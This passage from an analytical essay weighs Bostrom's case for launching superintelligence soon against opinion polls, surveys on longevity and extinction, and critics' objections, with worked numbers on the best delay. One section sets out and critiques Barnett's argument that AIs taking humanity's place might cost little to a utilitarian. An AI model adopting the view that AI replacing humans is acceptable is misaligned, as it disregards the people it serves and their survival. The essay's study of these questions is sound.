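Other pollsters have asked only whether the pace is right. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,549 adult citizens on May 9–11, 2026, and YouGov (2026) reports that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, 27 percent about right and 2 percent too slow. In another YouGov (2026) poll three weeks later, 65 percent said too fast and 1 percent too slow. People who thought AI was moving too fast did not necessarily want the government to slow it down, because the question was only about the pace.

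The Associated Press and the research center NORC got a similar result when they surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. In that survey, 64 percent said AI is developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, 76 percent to 54 percent.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said the companies should slow down. Eighty-six percent favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

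Fewer polls mention superintelligence, which is what Bostrom's argument is about. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it is safe. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by the progressive firm Data for Progress, more than two-thirds agreed with a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until there are rules for it, according to Common Dreams. Sponsors can choose wording that favors their position, but neutral pollsters also find majorities on the same side.

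As early as July 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with a negative view of AI in general rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in three years of YouGov polling. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

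All of these polls are American, but about 96 percent of people alive today live elsewhere. Pew Research Center (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. Pew did not ask how fast AI should be developed, but American polls probably overstate how much people in the rest of the world want to slow it down.

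### Older and younger respondents

Old people were the least keen on fast AI in the Axios Harris poll, where 91 percent of baby boomers supported slower AI, compared with 77 percent of Generation X, 63 percent of millennials and 74 percent of Generation Z. In YouGov's poll of early May 2026, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent of those under 30. If people answered these polls out of self-interest and believed that AI would soon cure aging, old people should be the keenest on speed, for the reasons given earlier.

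Other polls suggest the opposite. Voters under 30 were more cautious than those over 65 in the Fox News poll. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older in the AP-NORC poll. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), concern varied little with age except among the oldest people. About 80 percent of millennials, Generation X and baby boomers were concerned, compared with 72 percent of those born before 1946.

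Some of this may come from the wording of the Fox News question, which mentioned China. Republicans, who tend to be older, care more about competing with China. Young people also seem to be turning against AI because of work. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a year. So the 91 percent of boomers does not refute Bostrom's claim about age. It shows that old people do not expect AI to save them, but pollsters had not suggested to them that it might.

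### Beliefs behind the answers

Bostrom anticipates the conflict with public opinion in a footnote, where he suggests why what people say they want may differ from what would serve them. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterward, care about grandchildren or future generations, misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds most respectable.

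Different beliefs about the benefits probably explain much of the disagreement. When people think about AI, they think about jobs, electricity bills and chatbots, and few have heard that it might give them 1,400 years of life. In YouGov's poll of early May, 64 percent said AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8 percent said it was very likely to. People who expect the cures to go to others have little reason to accept the risks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) does describe Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI, even though they want to slow its development.

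Beliefs about danger are harder to infer from polls. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But a person can be somewhat concerned whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent, and those estimates lead to opposite recommendations in the models.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction this century from any cause. The median answer was 5 percent in each of two small American samples and 15 percent in a Chinese sample. If AI accounted for all of that 5 percent and research removed a tenth of the risk each year, launching at once would be best under Bostrom's basic model, even with the real death rate. A typical American who wants AI to slow down therefore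 doubts the benefits, thinks a launch today would carry more than a 5 percent risk of extinction, or cares about something the model omits.

Americans' average answers were much higher, at 15 and 20 percent, because some people gave very large numbers. Those people face no conflict, because at a 20 percent risk the same model recommends waiting about eight months at Bostrom's death rate and about a decade at the real one. So someone who corrects the death rate can accept the rest of Bostrom's framework and still tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

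### Whether people want much longer lives

People may also want the main benefit, a much longer life, less than Bostrom assumes. For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked roughly 2,000 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed aging and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six percent said no and 38 percent said yes, although 68 percent thought most other people would say yes. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

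The answers change when people can count on staying healthy. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 Americans how long they would want to live if they were guaranteed mental and physical health. About four in five wanted to live to 120 or longer, and roughly half of those wanted to live without any limit. Bostrom's case involves restored youth, so the second survey is closer to it.

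Neither survey asked what people would give up for the extra years. Someone could consistently accept 1,400 years as a gift but refuse to take a 5 percent chance of death for them. A modest ideal lifespan also doesn't imply that people should refuse every risk. If a 40-year-old American wants to live to 90 and no longer, only the years before 90 count. They can expect about 40 of those years without superintelligence and about 49 with it. If the alternative were never launching superintelligence, this person should still accept a risk of up to about 18 percent. That is far below 97 percent, and it would support a much longer wait for safety.

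### Wishes that go beyond one's own life

Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people have preferences that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. This objection would hold even if everyone understood the odds. Kulveit also expects people to quote the paper as general support for acceleration, though he thinks it assumes away nearly all the practical and moral problems.

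Bostrom agrees that people have these preferences. He responds to the wish to understand the world by saying that most people already don't understand how most devices and institutions work, and that AI could explain things better or even improve people's minds. This is reasonable, though someone who wants a familiar world may not want an improved mind. He leaves the wish that the world not end to a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he has not written.

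If someone alive today wants humanity to survive, a person-affecting view that counts what people want has to include that preference, even if it gives no weight to future generations themselves.

The effect depends on how strong the wish is. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and the real death rate stays constant, the best wait is 11.3 years. If people also care about humanity's survival as much as about 40 years of their own lives, roughly what the average person has left, the best wait rises only to 11.6 years, because each person in the model already stands to lose 1,400 years in a catastrophe. If they care about it as much as about 1,400 years of their own lives, the best wait rises to about 18 years. Many people would die for their children or their country, but that shows only that they value them at more than an ordinary lifespan, since nobody has had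 to choose between humanity and a thousand years of youth.

Philosophers also disagree about whether fulfilling such a wish makes a person better off. In an example from Parfit, you meet a sick stranger, hope that they recover, and never hear of them again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to believe that your life has gone better. A common response is to count only wishes about one's own life. A parent's hope that a child will flourish plausibly counts, while a hope that there will be people in the year 3000 may not. On the view that only experiences matter, either hope counts only through how it makes the person feel.

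So Kulveit's objection is strongest when it concerns children. To cover the wish that humanity survive, it needs a further claim, either that satisfying this wish is good for the person who has it, or that a decision about AI should respect what people want whether or not it is good for them. The second claim rests on consent, discussed earlier, rather than on anyone's interests.

### How bad people think extinction would be

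Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted his paper, made a similar objection more angrily. He said that on the paper's assumptions, the end of humanity doesn't matter if people now living stay happy until they die, and that hardly anyone shares this attitude. Governments make climate policy for decades ahead and plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Habryka said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everybody became infertile but otherwise lived happily.

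Barnett replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. If so, adding up their preferences gives much the same answer as adding up their welfare. Bostrom said that governments follow no single moral theory but come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed but said that caring less about future people is drastically different from not caring at all.

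Barnett's best evidence was a set of experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In one American sample, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad. To find out why, the researchers used a thought experiment of Parfit's, asking people to compare three outcomes in which a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 percent of people or everyone. A large majority ranked no deaths best and everyone's death worst. The researchers asked those people whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80 percent or between 80 percent and everyone. Anyone who picks the second finds extinction uniquely bad, for reasons beyond the number of deaths.

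Different groups read different versions of the question. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

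Barnett quoted the first row correctly. Without prompting, most people focus on the victims. But someone can pick the first difference and still care a great deal about the future. With today's population, the first difference is about 6.6 billion deaths, and the second is another 1.6 billion deaths plus the end of humanity. A person who counts every death equally could value humanity's future as highly as 4.9 billion lives and still consider the first difference greater. A presentist gives that future no value, so the experiment doesn't show that most people are presentists.

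It does suggest their concern has limits. In the earlier example of a 5 percent risk, a ten-year delay was better only if the future counted for more than about 10.5 billion lives. By that arithmetic, the majority in the first row should prefer to launch now.

The last row is more relevant, however, because advocates of speed expect a successful launch to bring a very long and much better future. When people imagine such a future, most of them do find extinction uniquely bad. Expecting that future therefore makes superintelligence more attractive, but also gives people more reason to be careful with it.

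The infertility version is close to Habryka's question for politicians. Large majorities in both countries ranked universal infertility as the worst of the three outcomes, as he would expect. But only a minority thought it was worse for the last 20 percent of people to become infertile than for the first 80 percent.

Coleman and colleagues also found that people were concerned about extinction, but within limits. About two-thirds of their American participants and 70 percent of their Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, neither of which is captured by counting life-years. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority, but another sample ranked extinction sixth among eight issues,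 behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### What people do

Barnett thinks behavior is a better guide than surveys to what people want, and that by almost every measure it shows little concern for the distant future. People discount the future heavily in their personal finances. Birth rates are falling nearly everywhere. Politicians argue mostly about the interests of people alive today. Climate change is the main exception, but even there the demand for cheap fossil fuels has won out. Bostrom adds that governments pay for current spending by leaving large debts to later generations.

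Most of these facts have other explanations. People save mainly for their own retirement or for emergencies, so the amount they save is weak evidence of how much they value the year 2200. China saves more than 40 percent of its national income, but that doesn't show that Chinese people are devoted to the far future. According to the United Nations, the average woman now has about 2.2 children, compared with 3.3 in 1990. But in 2023 Gallup found that Americans' ideal family had 2.7 children on average, about one more than American women were having. Many people seem to want more children than they can afford or manage.

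It is also hard to infer how much people care about extinction from what they do, because behavior shows how much someone values an outcome only when their choice can affect it. One person's savings or vote makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives, and everyone benefits from safety whether or not they paid for it. Even someone who cared intensely might reasonably spend the money on their family instead.

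Applied consistently, the test would also count against advocates of longer life. The US National Institute on Aging spends a little over $4 billion a year, much of it on Alzheimer's disease. Its total spending is less than a thousandth of what Americans spend on health care. Hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, and many people smoke. Spending on preventing catastrophes can be smaller still. The philosopher Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

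Low spending on aging research doesn't prove that people are content to die. Much ordinary health care goes to keeping old people alive, and a treatment that clearly reversed aging would surely find buyers. Small budgets for preventing extinction may likewise reflect doubt that the danger is real or that money would help. People's behavior supports Barnett's modest claim that they put their living families well ahead of distant descendants, but it can't show that they would risk those families, and everything that would come after them, for a faster cure.

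### A question that would test the argument

A direct test would put the benefits and the danger in the same question, which none of the polls on AI's pace described above did. It might read as follows:

> Scientists could launch a powerful AI today. There is a 20 percent chance that it would kill everyone. Otherwise, you and everyone else would have the health of a 20-year-old, probably for centuries. If they spent ten years making it safer first, that chance would fall to 7 percent, but about 8 percent of people alive today would die during the wait. Would you choose to launch now or wait?

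Pollsters could then vary the risk to find when each person changes their mind. They should tell people roughly how likely they are to live another ten years, because the right answer for someone who cares only about staying alive depends heavily on age. An 80-year-old American has an 80 percent chance of surviving the immediate launch, but about a 38 percent chance of surviving both the wait and the later launch. For a 20-year-old, waiting raises the chance of survival from 80 to about 92 percent.

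If most 80-year-olds chose the immediate launch and most 20-year-olds chose to wait, Bostrom's account of their interests would look right, and today's polls would mainly reflect other benefits and dangers that people have in mind. If 80-year-olds understood the odds and still chose to wait, they would be putting something ahead of their own survival. Pollsters could find out what by asking them to choose first for themselves alone, then for their families, and then for a world in which humanity would survive either way.

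Some people would reject the offer just because it came from AI, so part of the sample should hear about a medical technology with the same odds. Another part should hear that the launch is due in ten years and decide whether to bring it forward, since people often favor whatever looks like the default. Answers about large stakes and small chances are easy to shift. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority, and the median answer was 20 percent. When they first asked the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, the median for extinction fell to 9.5 percent.

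## Giving future people some weight

Few advocates of accelerating AI say that future people don't matter. Most say that people alive today count most, which can mean that each living person counts for more than each future person, or that the living as a group count for more than all future people combined. The difference matters because future people may vastly outnumber the living.

### How small a weight favors delay

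In the earlier example of a 5 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, a ten-year delay is better if humanity's future counts for more than about 10.5 billion present lives. If humanity lasts another thousand years after a successful launch, with ten billion people living in each century, there will be 100 billion future people. Delay is then better if each counts for more than about a tenth as much as a person alive today.

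Suppose one living person counts for as much as N future people. The next table shows the largest N at which waiting ten years is still at least as good as launching now. A figure below 1 means that a future person would have to count for more than a living one to justify waiting.

| Risk of launching now | Humanity lasts 1,000 more years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 9,500 | 9.5 million |
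| 1% | 1.2 | 1,200 | 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 110 | 110,000 |

*The Time Relative Account of Interests* defends giving some priority to particular individuals. It accepts impersonal reasons to create well-being, but holds that a reason to benefit a particular individual is sometimes stronger, even for the same amount of well-being. This priority could justify moving quickly if the future is short or the risk is low. But if humanity could last a million years, a living person would have to count for thousands of times as much as a future one to justify launching at a 5 percent risk, and so large a difference seems hard to defend.

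Other views subtract a fixed amount from the value of each life, so that adding people is good only if their lives are good enough. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, objects that this makes the value of a future depend on where one life ends and another begins. Someone who lived 1,400 years and forgot the early centuries might count as one person, with one subtraction, or as several people, with several subtractions. These views also do little to support accelerating AI. If future people live 1,400 good years each, subtracting the value of an ordinary 80-year life still leaves 94 percent of each life's value.

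### Giving up a tenth of life expectancy

A reader of Bostrom's paper calculated how long people could wait if they gave up part of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the basic model, with a 20 percent extinction risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch for people alive today comes after eight months and gives them 1,120 more years on average. People willing to give up a tenth of that, leaving them 1,008 years, would wait 11 years, which would lower the extinction risk from 18.6 percent to 6.3 percent. The same sacrifice would delay the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's main table, and by 10 to 20 years in many of them.

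If people gave up half of their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case. In the 20 percent example it would be about 38 years, and the risk would fall below half a percent. People would still have an average of more than 550 years ahead of them if the risk started at 20 percent or less, and more than 140 if it started at 80 percent.

The reader's calculation shows how much waiting a given sacrifice allows, but not whether the waiting is worth it. It assumes that people make the whole sacrifice even if the last years of waiting add hardly any safety. The reader acknowledged that waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress, and that it may be hard to justify if research removes 99 percent of the remaining risk each year.

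The calculation also uses Bostrom's death rate, which makes waiting look worse for people alive today than it is. With real death rates, which rise with age, the best wait for them is already nine and a half years, and if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, the wait could be about 26 years. Launching in 23 years instead of now would leave their average lifespan about the same and cut the extinction risk from 20 percent to under 2 percent.

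However, a society that gave up a tenth of its life expectancy for future generations would mostly be giving up the remaining lives of its older members.

### Whether large numbers make the living negligible

The usual case for putting the far future first is simple. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, explains that all the consequences of an act should count, however distant, and that far more people could live after the next few centuries than during them. Barnett's first argument is that this reasoning leads somewhere unacceptable:

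1. If humanity survives, more than 10^23 people could live in the future.
2. If each of them has significant moral weight, their combined interests outweigh those of the eight billion people alive today more than ten trillion times over.
3. Even a slight change in the chance that they will exist then matters more than anything that happens to people alive today.
4. A moral view on which living people barely matter is unacceptable.
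5. So possible future people do not each have significant weight.

One reply is that living people still count equally. China has about 3,600 times as many people as Iceland, so Icelanders would rarely decide a world vote, but each Icelander's vote would count as much as anyone else's. Barnett could fairly answer that equal weight is little comfort to people whose interests never change a decision.

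More importantly, giving each future person less weight doesn't solve the problem Barnett describes. If a future person counted for only a billionth as much as a living one, 10^23 future people would still count for as much as 100 trillion living people. To stop future people from outweighing everyone alive, a view has to cap their total weight. That cap can be well above zero, so Barnett's premises support capping the total weight of future people at least as well as they support ignoring them.

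The next table shows the best wait for different caps if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. It uses the real death rate, which rises with age, and no discounting.

| Most that all future people can count for | Best wait from a 5% risk | From a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 9.5 years |
| As much as everyone alive today | 4 years | 15 years |
| 10 times as much | 18 years | 30 years |
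| 100 times as much | 37 years | 49 years |

(The 15 years in the second row was 18 in the earlier calculation, which kept the death rate constant.)

Someone who thinks that living people together count for at least as much as all future people should therefore wait at most about 15 years if the risk starts at 20 percent, and about four if it starts at 5 percent. Oddly, once the future is long enough to reach the cap, making it a thousand times longer gives future people no more weight.

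Discounting later years also limits the total. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future with today's population is worth 100 years of everyone's life. After a successful launch, people alive today would enjoy about 93 of those 100 years, because they would live so long. People born later would add only 7, too few to change most results. At a rate of 0.1 percent, people born later would add about 417 years, compared with 583 for people alive today. This kind of discounting violates Mogensen's principle that distance in time doesn't matter, which many philosophers accept.

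### Whether AIs could take humanity's place

Barnett's second argument accepts equal concern for all future beings, and claims that the usual case for delay does not follow from it.

1. The usual case says that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, so even a small cut in the risk justifies a long delay.
2. An asteroid could destroy that value, but AIs that replaced humanity would probably build a civilization of their own.
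3. A utilitarian gives equal weight to equal well-being, whether a human or a machine enjoys it.
4. Advocates of delay have given little evidence that AI lives would be worth less than those of human descendants.
5. So what a utilitarian can be sure of losing in an AI takeover is the lives of people now living, and faster medical progress might save many of those people.

Barnett concludes that people who call a takeover an astronomical loss usually value the human species for its own sake. He grants that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, such as by arguing that AIs would not be conscious or would cause great suffering, but says advocates rarely do. He also compares a takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone who runs the world dies and new people take over.

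The fourth premise has to be stronger than it first appears. Suppose there could be 10^17 future people, and that there is a 1 percent chance that AIs would feel nothing and a 99 percent chance that their lives would be as good as human ones. A takeover would then lose the equivalent of 10^15 lives on average, far more than the number of people alive today. Barnett answers that an AI civilization might also be much better than a human one. But if it were better on average, a utilitarian would have an enormous reason to want the takeover, and the decision would still depend on the far future. To make it depend on people alive today, Barnett needs the first argument, or the separate claim that nobody can predict the far future.

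Treating individuals as replaceable also weakens the case for cures. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) explains that theories concerned only with total welfare favor extending lives over creating new people only if doing so produces more welfare, so equally happy newborns could make up for people who die during a delay. Barnett avoids this conclusion by caring specially about people who are already alive and impartially about everyone who might come later. This is consistent, but it goes beyond utilitarianism too. Caring specially about human descendants as well adds another attachment of the same general kind.

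The comparison with generations is also imperfect. Parents usually choose to have children, pass on many of their values, and hand over control gradually without being killed. Barnett points out that people will shape AIs through training, so AIs may inherit human values too. How much they inherit is one of the main things extra safety research could affect.

Barnett uses a choice between two futures to suggest that most people care more about individuals than about the species. In one, everyone alive today gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone alive today suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to choose the first, and they probably would. But living people fare so differently in the two futures that the choice is only weak evidence of how much people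 care about the species. A fairer test would give everyone the same life and death in both futures and vary only who came afterward.

### What earlier generations would have done

Habryka objected that, under Bostrom's analysis, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. He thought if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago, or at least grown much less.

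As a claim about history, this is wrong, because no earlier generation had a comparable prospect. Suppose people with an average of 30 years left had an elixir that would either give everyone 1,400 years or kill everyone. Even without discounting, Bostrom's simplest model would recommend taking it only if the chance of success was above 2.1 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the chance would have to be above 48 percent. Alchemists never had a chance of success close to even the lower figure. Elixirs of immortality probably did kill several Chinese emperors, but they didn't endanger everyone else.

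The objection is stronger as a thought experiment. Suppose people in the year 1200 had an elixir with a 5 percent chance of working and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. Taking it would have raised their expected remaining life from 30 years to 70, so the simplest model would have favored it. Demographers roughly estimate that 35 billion people have been born since then, and a presentist in 1200 would have given them no weight. Most people alive today would surely say the gamble was wrong.

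Even modest concern for the future is enough to reject that gamble. If each person alive in 1200 had valued humanity's survival as much as 43 years of their own life, they should have refused. But for a launch today at a 20 percent risk, the average person would have to value humanity's survival at more than 5,400 years of their own life to prefer never launching. Much less concern would justify a temporary delay.

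Habryka's worry also applies to smaller gains. Suppose five successive generations each accept a 10 percent risk of extinction to add 20 years to their members' lives. Each gamble raises the life expectancy of the people who take it, but the five together carry a 41 percent chance of extinction. This is less of a problem for Bostrom's main example, because people who already expected to live 1,400 years would have little reason to take another such risk.

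### Studying one moral view at a time

Bostrom's defense is that if ethics is complicated, it may help to "isolate and analyze one element at a time". He suggests that the person-affecting view could be one group in a "moral parliament", a way of deciding how to act when unsure about ethics. Each moral theory gets seats according to how plausible it is, and its delegates bargain with the others. Bostrom also notes that several of his earlier papers, including *Astronomical Waste*, mostly used the impersonal perspective, and asks whether Habryka would condemn those too.

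Habryka replied that the earlier papers, as he remembered them, argued more for their moral assumptions, while the new one often states its conclusions without the "if". He also said that the assumptions determine the answer, since people should obviously gamble if only living people matter and only AI can make them immortal. This second claim is too strong, because the same moral assumption can support anything from an immediate launch to a wait of several decades, depending on the risk and the rate of safety progress.

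Häggström objects to the order of Bostrom's work. He says Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the person-affecting analysis now and leave the impersonal one for a future that a misaligned superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom himself says the impersonal analysis might never get done.

Analyzing views separately is reasonable, but a moral parliament could not combine them just by averaging the launch dates they recommend. Its delegates would need to know how much each side loses when the date moves. Suppose the extinction risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. At the real death rate, launching in fifteen years instead of ten would mean about 120 million more expected deaths among people alive today, but would cut the extinction risk from 7 percent to 4.1 percent. Delegates for future people would favor the delay if they valued humanity's future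 at more than about 4.3 billion present lives, and could offer the other side something in return, such as more money for research on aging. Bostrom's equations can be used to calculate these losses, but his tables mostly give the best dates for people alive today, without showing how little those people would lose by waiting somewhat longer.
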